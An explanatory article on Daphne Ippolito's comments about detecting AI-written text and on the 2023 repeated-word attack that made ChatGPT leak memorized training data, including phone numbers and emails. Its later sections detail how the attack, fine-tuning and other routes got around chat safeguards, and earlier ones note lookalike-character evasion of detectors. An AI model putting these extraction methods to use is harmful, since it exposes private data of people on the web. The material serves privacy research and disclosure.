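# Daphne Ippolito's press comments on AI text detection, the ChatGPT repeated-word attack and privacy

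## Who Daphne Ippolito is and what the press has asked

Daphne Ippolito is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write by predicting what comes next in large amounts of text. Much of her research is about how machine-written text differs from human writing, and how much of its training text a model can reproduce word for word. Reporters have mostly asked her how to recognize AI-written text. She also helped develop a 2023 attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training text, which has consequences for the privacy of anyone whose details are on the web.

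### Career

Ippolito earned her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, where Professor Chris Callison-Burch advised her jointly with Douglas Eck of Google. According to *Daphne Ippolito*, MIT's profile of her from a 2021 programme for young researchers, she had by then begun working part-time at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research unit.

Ippolito's dissertation, *Understanding the Limitations of Using Large Language Models for Text Generation* (2021), is the best single guide to her work. In it she argued that researchers need to understand these models better before anyone can safely deploy them widely. She concentrated on two ways their output differs from human writing. Their word choices make the text distinguishable from a person's, and they tend to copy from their training data (the text a model learned from) when a user has asked for something new. The rest of the dissertation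 is about tools for fiction writers, who may find a model's odd word choices and inventions helpful. She did all of this work with collaborators at Penn and Google.

Daphne Ippolito received her doctorate in 2022 and became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in autumn 2023, according to her Google Research staff profile, *Daphne Ippolito*. Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023, and she kept a post there. She describes her current roles in *Daphne Ippolito*, a page on the website of the research funder Schmidt Sciences. She is an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, an affiliate of its Machine Learning Department and its CyLab Security and Privacy Institute, and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. At Google DeepMind she has worked on PaLM, a large model that Google announced in 2022, and on Gemma, a family of smaller models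 that anyone can download. Her account is undated, but *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, also lists her at both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind.

The Google post matters for reading her press comments. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Ippolito was working for a competitor when she talked about it.

### The press items

Ippolito's press comments begin in late 2022 with fiction writing, when Popular Science's *Google's AI has a long way to go before writing the next great novel* covered Wordcraft, a text editor in which a writer could ask Google's conversational model LaMDA for plot ideas, descriptions or rewrites. For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) had commissioned 13 professional writers to write stories with it. Some of them found its prose plain and monotone. Ippolito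 suggested that parameter-efficient tuning, which retrains only a small part of a model or a small addition to it, might yield other styles, such as Shakespeare's. She also said that Wordcraft might not be the best design for a writing assistant, since that depends on what the writer wants help with. Two years later she and two co-authors used parameter-efficient tuning to make Llama 2, an open model, imitate ten authors. Its output came to resemble each author's vocabulary and sentence structure.

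MIT Technology Review's *How to spot AI-generated text* is the fullest record of Ippolito's views. The reporter Melissa Heikkilä published it on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Heikkilä consulted Ippolito as an expert, alongside researchers from the AI company Hugging Face and the University of British Columbia, but much of what Ippolito said came from her own studies. The companion newsletter includes another comment from Ippolito, on the difficulty of finding training data free of AI-written text.

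Penn Engineering's magazine article *In Question* also quotes Ippolito on how researchers usually run detection studies and why she and her co-authors ran theirs differently. The university is writing about its own research, so the article counts for less as outside scrutiny. How-To Geek's *How to Tell If an Article Was Written by ChatGPT* attributes advice to her, apparently taken from the MIT Technology Review article rather than a new interview.

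| Date | Where | Subject | Ippolito's role | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Popular Science | Wordcraft and writing style | Member of the research team | Paraphrase |
| 19 December 2022 | MIT Technology Review | Recognizing AI-written text | Expert, partly on her own studies | Quotation and paraphrase |
| December 2022 | Heikkilä's newsletter | Training data; signs of AI-written text | Expert | Quotation and paraphrase |
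| Undated, about 2023 | Penn Engineering | How detection studies work | Co-leader of the study | Quotation |
| Undated, about 2023 | How-To Geek | Recognizing AI-written text | Expert, at second hand | Paraphrase |

There appears to be no public press comment from Ippolito by name on the 2023 attack or on users' privacy. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* credits the findings to the researchers as a group, and Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications* quotes an outside consultant. In *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI on government jobs*, Robinson-Johnson (2025) reported on a Carnegie Mellon summit where speakers discussed both chatbots and privacy without mentioning her. The available sources for her position on those subjects are papers and a blog post that she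 wrote with others.

### How a language model writes a sentence

Take the sentence "It takes five minutes to make a cup of coffee." A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For simplicity, let every word here be one token. The model's job is to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, as Ippolito set out in her dissertation:

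P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is "It", w₂ is "takes", and the bar means "given". A good model gives natural-sounding sentences a high probability and gibberish a low one.

Older models estimated these probabilities by counting. A 3-gram model uses only the two preceding words, so at the end of the example it bases its prediction on "cup of", and the earlier references to five minutes and making have no effect. It also gives zero probability to any continuation absent from its training text unless an engineer corrects for that. Modern models replace the table of counts with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and uses the vectors so far to compute a predicted vector for the next position. It then scores every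 token in its vocabulary by comparing that token's vector with the prediction.

The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose only four tokens could follow "It takes five minutes to make a cup of", and the model scored "coffee" at 5, "tea" at 4, "soup" at 2 and "gravel" at −3. The probabilities would be about 70.5% for coffee, 25.9% for tea, 3.5% for soup and 0.02% for gravel. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

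The model still has to pick one token, using a rule called the decoding strategy, which engineers can change without altering the network. If the rule is to take the most likely token, the model always picks coffee. If the rule is to draw at random according to the probabilities, it picks tea about one time in four and gravel about once in 4,000. A common compromise is to discard the unlikely tokens before drawing. Keeping only the top two would leave coffee at 73% and tea at 27%, and would rule out gravel but also soup, which is a sensible choice. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

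One chapter of Ippolito's dissertation examines the drawbacks of this compromise. Practitioners tend to choose settings that produce text readers like but with fewer rare words, and the loss of those words leaves statistical traces in the text. Her remarks to MIT Technology Review about common words and typos draw on that work.

### Training and chat tuning

The scores come from training. The network starts with random parameters, so at first "gravel" is about as likely as "coffee". The training procedure then goes through the training data and, at each position, adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the figures above, the penalty is 0.35 if the next word is "coffee" and 3.35 if it is "soup".

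Zhang and colleagues say this takes trillions of tokens of text, scraped from the web without curation. Leading AI developers also train on their users' conversations with chatbots, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025). In the newsletter, Ippolito told Heikkilä that developers should ask whether a model really has to learn from "the entirety of the internet", or whether they could select high-quality text instead.

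After this process, a model can continue text but is not yet an assistant. Given the coffee sentence, it might add a paragraph about grinding beans, because that is how such a sentence continues on a web page. Developers therefore train it further to behave as a chatbot, a step that the researcher Terra Blevins describes in Northeastern University's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information back to us*. After this chat tuning, the model responds to the same sentence as a message, and might reply that an espresso takes less time than that. It still works by predicting one token after another. Chat tuning adjusts the network already trained on web text, so what that network stored earlier can survive.

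### Memorization

Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to whatever token came next. The network can do this by learning something general, such as that people put coffee in cups, or by storing a particular passage. Memorization means storing training text so that the model can reproduce it exactly or nearly so.

It is hard to tell memorization from general learning based on one short sentence. A model that finishes "a cup of" with "coffee" may have seen that exact sentence many times or never. But if a model is given the opening of a blog post and produces the writer's name and ten-digit phone number as they appear later in the post, it probably memorized them.

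In her dissertation, Ippolito noted that GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, could accurately produce the first several paragraphs of *Harry Potter* when given only the first sentence. She asked whether such text should count as human-written or machine-generated. The question matters for detection because a machine produced the text, but a person chose every word. She also pointed out that memorization makes the models look better than they are, since an evaluator may credit a model with composing a passage it had memorized.

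None of this means a model is a searchable copy of its training data. Nicholas Carlini, who has written several papers with Ippolito, argues in *Privacy Copyright and Generative Models* that models sometimes copy what they learned from, but not always.

### Reading a quotation

Press reports of Ippolito's comments can preserve her advice while changing the wording. MIT Technology Review reported her advice to look for implausible statements, such as an AI claiming that a cup of coffee takes 60 minutes to make. The coffee example is not in quotation marks, so it may be the reporter's wording. A later How-To Geek article gives the same advice but changes the time to two hours and presents the example as a direct quote from Ippolito. That article adds no evidence of its own about what she thinks.

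Direct quotation is better, but the quoted words may not be the speaker's own. In *Real or Fake Text?*, a February 2023 article for Penn's engineering school, Fischler (2023) described the usual yes-or-no design of detection studies in the writer's own voice. When Fischler reworked the piece for the Penn Engineering magazine, nearly the same sentences appeared as a quotation from Ippolito, with an added remark that the design was "not ideal for training users". The explanation may have been hers from the start, or she may have approved wording that someone else had drafted. The quotation is therefore good evidence that she accepts the description but weak evidence that she chose the words.

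Reporters also print only part of what an expert says. Ippolito's comment about filtering training data appears in Heikkilä's newsletter but not in the main article, although both probably draw on the same conversation. The absence of a comment from one article is therefore weak evidence that she has no view on the subject.

Every direct quotation from Ippolito about how AI-written text looks comes from December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and the studies behind her remarks had used earlier models. The quotations are sound evidence of what she thought about the language models of that time, but it would take experiments to learn whether the same telltale signs still appear in text from newer models.

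## Whether AI-written text can be recognized

In December 2022, Ippolito told MIT Technology Review that AI-written text contains the word "the" too often, that a typo suggests a human writer, and that people can learn to spot machine-written text. She also said she would welcome a browser plug-in that flagged it.

### Too many uses of "the"

Ippolito said that, given enough text, "a really easy cue is the word 'the' occurs too many times". The article attributed this to next-word prediction, which makes a model favour common words. That is only part of the explanation, because the excess comes from the decoding strategy, the method the program uses to choose words from the model's probabilities. If a model had learned the frequencies of English perfectly, and the program drew words at random according to the model's probabilities, "the" would appear about as often as it does in human writing.

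Suppose that at one point in a sentence a model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and "a" a probability of 0.2, and divides the other 0.4 among thousands of rarer words. If the program keeps only the top two words, it has to rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. "The" rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, and "a" rises to about 0.33. Over a hundred such positions, "the" would appear about 67 times instead of 40. In practice, programs keep many more than two words, so the distortion is smaller and takes a longer text to detect.

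Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, measured the effect on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They compared three decoding strategies:

- Untruncated sampling draws from the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.
- Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, in this case 40.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the likeliest tokens up to a set total probability, in this case 96%. It keeps few tokens when the model is nearly certain of the next word and hundreds when it is not.

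For each strategy they collected more than 200,000 machine-written passages and a similar number of human ones from the web. They cut the passages to ten lengths, from 2 to 192 tokens, and trained a separate classifier for each length using BERT, a Google language model designed to analyse text. They also trained a much simpler program based only on how often each token appeared.

Human raters saw the first 16 tokens of a passage, guessed who had written it, and guessed again each time the excerpt doubled in length. Crowd workers were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. University students did better after the researchers had walked them through ten examples, reaching 71.4% on the full passages. The results at 192 tokens, by strategy, were:

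| Decoding strategy | BERT classifier | Word counts only | Trained students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (40 tokens) | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus (96%) | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 59% | 71% |

The text that fooled people most often was the easiest for software to detect. People notice odd words and contradictions, which come largely from unlikely tokens. Excluding those tokens, as top-k sampling does, prevents many of the mistakes but also narrows the vocabulary. Readers do not count common words, so they miss the narrower vocabulary, but a classifier can detect it easily. For the first token of a passage, top-k sampling put 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while in human writing the same share was spread over at least 1,100.

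The word-count program comes closest to testing Ippolito's cue. It did well on top-k text and only a little better than chance on the rest, so the cue depended heavily on the settings. BERT had a similar weakness. After training on top-k text, it scored 44% on untruncated text, worse than guessing.

Newer models probably do not overuse common words in this way. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) matched 1,992 human passages with passages on the same subjects from each of four recent models. They measured variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. Every model's text was more varied than the human text in all six genres. In blog posts, for example, the ratio was 0.71 for humans and 0.82 for Claude Opus 4. The ratio does not count "the" specifically, and the researchers had told the models not to copy the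 originals' wording, but a text that relies on a few common words should still score lower than a human one.

Word choice is still a clue, but the words that give AI text away are now fancier. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked skilled readers to explain their judgments. The clues these readers cited most often were words such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "significantly". They also noticed that the models use synonyms such as "notes" and "explains" where human journalists keep writing "says".

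### Typos

Ippolito's remark about typos has held up better. She told the magazine that a typo is a good sign of a human writer because language models "very, very rarely make typos". The skilled readers in the study by Russell and colleagues knew that people make more grammatical errors than models do, while the unskilled readers believed the opposite.

The clue works in one direction only, because a clean text may come from a model or from a careful writer with a good editor. The clue is also easy to fake, since anyone can ask a model for casual prose or add a few mistakes afterwards. One of the five skilled readers, who relied too much on signs of informality, caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers had o1-pro disguise its articles as human writing, the same reader caught none.

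### Whether people can learn to spot it

Ippolito's evidence that people can learn to recognize AI-written text came from a game. She suggested that two students build it as their final project while she was co-teaching a course at the University of Pennsylvania in 2020, according to Penn Engineering. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) introduced the resulting website, Real or Fake Text, in *RoFT*. A player reads a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A person wrote the opening, but a language model may have written the rest. The player tries to stop at the first machine-written sentence. An exact guess earns five points, a late guess earns one point less for each sentence of delay, and an early guess earns nothing.

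Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) studied 241 players, all students on an artificial intelligence course. They kept 21,646 of the 42,165 judgments they collected, discarding the rest partly because some students had found that always guessing the same late sentence earned easy points. Players found the exact sentence where the machine-written text began 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. When a passage contained machine-written text, they chose a sentence somewhere within it 72.3% of the time.

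Only the second of the two groups of players improved with practice, although the magazine reported that players "got gradually better over time". Students in the first group received the same course credit whatever they scored. The second group received credit in proportion to their points, along with a detailed guide to the mistakes that models make. They also played far more, averaging 148 rounds in the final data, compared with 46 for the first group. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the guide, the reward and the extra practice, although in the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score.

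The game also supports the rest of Ippolito's advice, at least for the models of the time. Lapses of common sense, such as a recipe that calls for cream but doesn't list it as an ingredient, were among the most reliable clues. Bad grammar was the least reliable, as her remark about typos suggests. But nearly all the machine-written text came from GPT-2 and another model of similar size, and both often made common-sense mistakes.

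Training helped less with the next generation of models, raising people's accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55% in the research that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes. The strongest evidence for Ippolito's view came later, from Russell and colleagues, who gave readers 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI models. Four people who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used them for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, even though some had been paraphrased or otherwise disguised.

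The researchers gave none of the five training or feedback, so their skill probably came from working with the models. This supports Ippolito's claim that looking at a lot of generated text helps. It is weaker evidence of how many people could reach that level, because the researchers found one excellent reader and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. Professional experience with writing is not enough. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of detection studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognized only 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Chris Callison-Burch, Ippolito's former adviser and a co-author of the game study, told WHYY, a public broadcaster in Philadelphia, that studies do not show that people are good at detection in all conditions.

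### What a false positive rate means

Software can check far more text than five skilled readers, but its mistakes can do harm. Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 90 of those. If the false positive rate is 1%, the detector also flags 9 of the 900 human-written essays. If the rate is 5%, it flags 45 of them, so students wrote a third of the 135 flagged essays themselves.

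More generally, if AI wrote a share *p* of the essays, the detector catches a share *c* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, then:

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]

The share of false accusations depends on how common AI writing is as well as on the detector. If AI had written only 10 of the 1,000 essays, a detector with the same 90% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 9 of them and about 10 essays written by people, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

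*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which Ippolito co-authored, tested 12 detectors on a benchmark of more than 6 million texts from 11 models, in eight genres ranging from news to poetry. It compared the detectors at the same false positive rate, 5%. The commercial tool Originality.ai did best on unaltered text, catching 85% of the AI-written passages. ZeroGPT's lowest possible false positive rate was 16.9%.

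Accuracy often fell sharply when the text came from an unfamiliar source. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 99% of the text from ChatGPT but only 29% from the open model Mistral without chat tuning. Changing the decoding strategy also lowered accuracy. A repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, cut it by up to 38 percentage points.

Simple edits affected detectors unevenly. Replacing some letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets reduced Originality.ai's accuracy from 85% to 9%, while GPTZero's barely changed. Adding common misspellings lowered most detectors' accuracy by only a few points, so typos misled the software less than they would mislead a reader who takes them as proof of a human author.

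Dugan and colleagues opposed any use of detectors to discipline people. They pointed out that an accusation can cause serious harm even when it is correct, and cited earlier evidence that detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often. Ippolito made this statement jointly with her co-authors, but it is her clearest on how people should use detectors.

### How well detectors work now

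The best detectors have improved greatly since then. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial products on 1,992 human passages written before 2020. At a moderate threshold, Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged about 0.1% and GPTZero about 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1% and 3% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. An older open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages, so results for one product are a poor guide to another.

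General-purpose models can now do the same job. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. At Gemini's false positive rate, the university in the example would make about one false accusation per 11,000 essays. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the research organization Epoch AI also found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero in a test of 495 human passages.

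Missed AI text is now the larger problem. Epoch AI found that all three commercial detectors caught nearly everything that models wrote from a plain request. When researchers showed a model five passages by a particular author and asked it to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing.

Detectors can also fail when a new model is released. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal. They then trained detectors on each company's older models and tested them on its next one, with the false positive rate set at 1%. Most detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but detection fell to 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. These were the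 two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors. A detector based only on word frequencies also failed after such large changes, which is another reason not to rely on a fixed list of telltale words.

Running more detectors can catch more AI-written text, but it also flags more human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, one for each model version, and counted an abstract as AI-written if at least one detector flagged it. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts, although each detector alone flagged only 1%. In the essay example, that would mean more than 100 false accusations. Pangram, by contrast, flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

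A flag from one of the best detectors is therefore fairly strong evidence that AI wrote a text, while a clean result is much weaker evidence that a person did. For those detectors only, this weakens the objection that false positives make disciplinary use unfair. Jabarian and Imas, like Epoch AI, report false positive rates by genre, not by the writer's first language, so neither set of results shows whether non-native writers still face more false accusations.

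### What counts as AI-written

Better software cannot settle what counts as AI-written text. A student may write an essay and ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, or supply the ideas and have the chatbot write every sentence. Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers have no consistent definition of what they are trying to detect. They conclude that a detector's result should serve only as a reference and never as the deciding evidence.

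Disagreement over what counts as AI text affects the measurements. Desai and colleagues counted a human text as AI prose if a model had edited it at all, and in one set of lightly edited texts the model had typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. The two definitions differed so much that the researchers left Pangram out of that part of the comparison.

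Counting partial AI use also raises the false positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay as AI-written. But when the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when they included "mixed" labels. A university that wants to punish light AI editing would therefore have to use the detectors' least reliable results.

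### A browser plug-in

When Ippolito wished for a plug-in that would flag machine-written text on any web page, a tool that did part of this already existed. Digital Trends had covered GPTrue or False, a Chrome and Firefox extension that estimated whether GPT-2 had written a passage of at least 50 words. Users had to select the passage themselves, and the extension covered no other models. A more recent add-on, *AI Text Detector* by TheBox193, scans whole pages and highlights phrases and formatting that AI models overuse. Its developer compiled the list of phrases and formatting largely from observation and web searches, and expects it to have many gaps.

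A better plug-in is now technically possible, but running it on every page would be expensive. Desai and colleagues calculate that checking 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words costs $376 with Pangram at its standard price, or $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Someone who opens 50 pages of that length a day would pay about $19 a day with Pangram or $1.35 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Much of the text on the web is also very short. On restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. A person who scrolled past 200 such reviews, all by real customers, would see about five false warnings with Pangram and about seven with GPTZero. These warnings do less damage than a false accusation against a student, so an imperfect detector is safer in a plug-in than in a disciplinary hearing. Readers would still have to work out whether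 a review was honest, since people write fake reviews too. Similarly, Dugan and colleagues argued in 2024 that much AI-written text is now legitimate, and that finding misinformation and abuse should take priority over identifying machine-written text.

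## How repeating a word made ChatGPT reveal training data

AI text detectors look for text that a machine composed, but the 2023 attack on ChatGPT produced passages that people had written and the model had memorized. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues described the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which they released on 28 November 2023 with a blog post in the whole team's name.

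Ippolito was one of the paper's ten authors, but no news report appears to quote her on the attack, which Milad Nasr discovered. According to the paper's note on contributions, she helped prepare the figures and analyse the data. Five colleagues searched the web by hand for about 500 passages that ChatGPT might have copied, and she analysed the results. The paper's arguments belong to all ten authors.

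### Extractable and discoverable memorization

In the earlier example, a blog post contains the writer's phone number. If a researcher who has the post enters the text leading up to the number and the model completes it, the number is discoverably memorized. If someone who has never seen the post can find a prompt that makes the model produce the number, it is extractably memorized. Extractable memorization should worry the blogger more, because it can reveal the number to people who don't have the post.

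More formally, let Gen(p) be the text a model produces from a prompt p:

- A passage x is discoverably memorized if the training data contain p followed directly by x, and Gen(p) = x.
- A passage x from the training data is extractably memorized if someone without access to those data can construct a prompt p for which Gen(p) = x.

Earlier studies had found that many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given the start of a passage. Actual attacks had recovered far less, about 0.00001% for GPT-2. Nasr and colleagues found that most of this gap arose because researchers had been checking the output by hand and missing much of the training data in it.

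The two measures still differed when the team compared them on 16,647 passages for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. The model had discoverably memorized 5,010 of the passages, and an attack using random snippets of Wikipedia extracted 1,799 of those, a little over a third. The attack also extracted 618 passages that the test for discoverable memorization had missed.

### The attack

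When the team prompted ChatGPT with random snippets of text, its output contained almost no copied training data. They collected 50 million tokens from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version they studied, and only 0.02% belonged to a copied passage, compared with at least 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the conversational tuning. Either ChatGPT had memorized very little, or its chat tuning was preventing it from reproducing what it had memorized.

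The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then began producing unrelated text, a shift they call divergence. Most of that text was nonsense, but some came directly from the training data. In one case, ChatGPT produced the email signature of a company's founder, including a phone number.

The attack's success depended heavily on the repeated word. Words of two or more tokens never worked. Among single-token words, "company" produced more than 164 times as much training text as "know".

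### Checking that the text was real

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the team needed a substitute. They merged four public collections of training text, mostly from the web, into a nine-terabyte dataset. They counted output as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, matched text in the dataset exactly. They chose that length after checking how much recent news articles overlapped with older text by chance. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

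Searching nine terabytes for matches would be very slow without an index, so the team used a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can search it like a dictionary, by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the text, and repeating with the rest. Searching a trillion positions this way takes about 40 steps.

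A match is strong evidence of copying, but the automatic check can miss copied text because ChatGPT probably learned from pages outside the collection. Of 494 pieces of ChatGPT output, the automatic check found 70 in the collection, while people searching Google by hand found 150 on the web. The automatic counts are therefore probably too low, perhaps by half, although some of the difference may arise because the people also accepted passages that matched almost exactly.

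### What the team measured and what it estimated

The team extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same $200. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long.

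| Figure | What it refers to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 (27,171 in the later version) | Distinct memorized passages, for about $200 | Measured |
| Over 5% | Share of output copied from the web, in the strongest setting | Measured |
| 16.9% | Share of 15,000 tested generations containing memorized personal data | Measured |
| At least 1.5 million | Distinct 50-token sequences ChatGPT had memorized | Extrapolated |
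| About a gigabyte | Total text ChatGPT had memorized | Extrapolated |

Vice's *ChatGPT Can Reveal Personal Information From Real People, Google Researchers Show* and 404 Media both quoted a figure of 16.9%. This was the share of output from the team's attack that contained personal data, not the share of ordinary chats that did. "Personal data" included web addresses and social media handles as well as phone numbers. In the later version of the paper, software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses flagged 1,455 of 15,309 divergent generations, or 9.5%. That version also gives a figure of 16.9%, but for the share of copied tokens in a separate attack.

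The estimates of total memorization are much less certain. One uses the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next item will be new by dividing the number of items seen only once by the total number of observations. Suppose a researcher has found 100 distinct passages, 93 of them once, 4 twice and 3 three times. That makes 110 observations, so the chance that the next passage will be new is about 93 ÷ 110, or 85%. Over 93% of the memorized strings in ChatGPT's output also appeared only once, which suggests that the team had seen a small part of what the model had memorized.

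Nasr and colleagues consider even their estimate of 1.5 million very poor, because the method needed far more data before it worked on GPT-Neo. They reached the gigabyte figure by assuming that ChatGPT would keep yielding new passages roughly as GPT-Neo did. They actually extracted several megabytes from ChatGPT. The abstract blurs this difference by listing ChatGPT among the models from which an attacker can extract "gigabytes", and 404 Media quoted that sentence in full.

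### Why testing the chatbot was not enough

The researchers argued that a company that tests only the chat-tuned model can miss what the model has memorized. Their best evidence is a test on the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had revealed under attack. They gave ChatGPT each passage without its last 50 tokens and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a similar OpenAI model without conversational tuning completed 75%. An auditor who relied on this standard test would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorized almost none of the passages.

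The peer-reviewed version adds evidence that does not depend on repeated words. The researchers used OpenAI's customization service to retrain GPT-3.5 to continue text instead of conversing. The share of copied tokens in its output rose from 0.08% to 16.87%, excluding anything that appeared in the retraining examples. The same approach raised GPT-4's share from 0.60% to 11.35%, even though the repeated-word attack had failed on that model. A small amount of retraining could hardly have taught the models so much unrelated web text, so they must have memorized it earlier.

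This is a good reason to test a model before its chat tuning, but such a test cannot show how often users would see the stored text. The researchers therefore wanted companies to also test the finished product and any filters around it. Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses* quoted their joint complaint that the flaw "should've, would've, could've been found earlier".

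### OpenAI's response

In the blog post, the authors distinguished an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. The exploit was the request to repeat a word, which a company could easily block. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorized training text and could stop acting as an assistant, and blocking one kind of request would fix neither problem.

OpenAI's response, as far as is publicly known, fits this description. When 404 Media tried the attack for its first report, ChatGPT refused the request, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. Soon afterwards, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as breaches of its rules. OpenAI's undated *Privacy designed with intelligence* says that, after initial training, the company trains its models further to repeat less training data and to refuse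 requests for private information. That may well make leaks rarer, but it is the same kind of safeguard that the attack got around, and it doesn't show that the stored text is gone.

Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that the repeated-word attack no longer worked, but that divergence in general remained a problem. *How Strangers Got My Email Address From ChatGPT's Model* (2023) describes how a separate team got around GPT-3.5 Turbo's privacy restrictions in autumn 2023 and obtained the email addresses of more than 30 New York Times employees. It is unclear whether this happened before or after OpenAI blocked the repeated-word attack, so it shows only that there was more than one way to extract data.

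*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) gives clearer evidence from later models. Its experiments, run in August and September 2025, recovered copyrighted text despite the safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one of the harder targets, required many more attempts (20 times as many in one example) and eventually refused to continue. Safeguards can evidently make extraction much more laborious, which the distinction between exploit and vulnerability tends to obscure.

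### Why repetition causes divergence

The 2023 paper offered only a guess about why the attack worked. During training, developers join many documents together with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. The researchers suspected that repeating one word many times has a similar effect, so the model stops following the request and starts a new document. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, they found that the internal signals for a repeated word became more and more like those for the marker that begins a text.

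*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in open models. It involves attention, the step in which a model combines information from the tokens so far as a weighted average. Models tend to give the first token of a text an unusually large weight, which seems to help them write fluently. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and then a few units in the network, called neurons, greatly enlarge the marked token's vector.

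The average of many identical things is the same as one of them. Suppose an instruction takes up five tokens and every token gets equal weight. The instruction supplies half of the average after five repetitions of a word, but only about 1% after 500. By then, the latest repetition looks almost exactly like a word standing alone at the start of a text, so the network treats it as a first token and gives it far too much weight.

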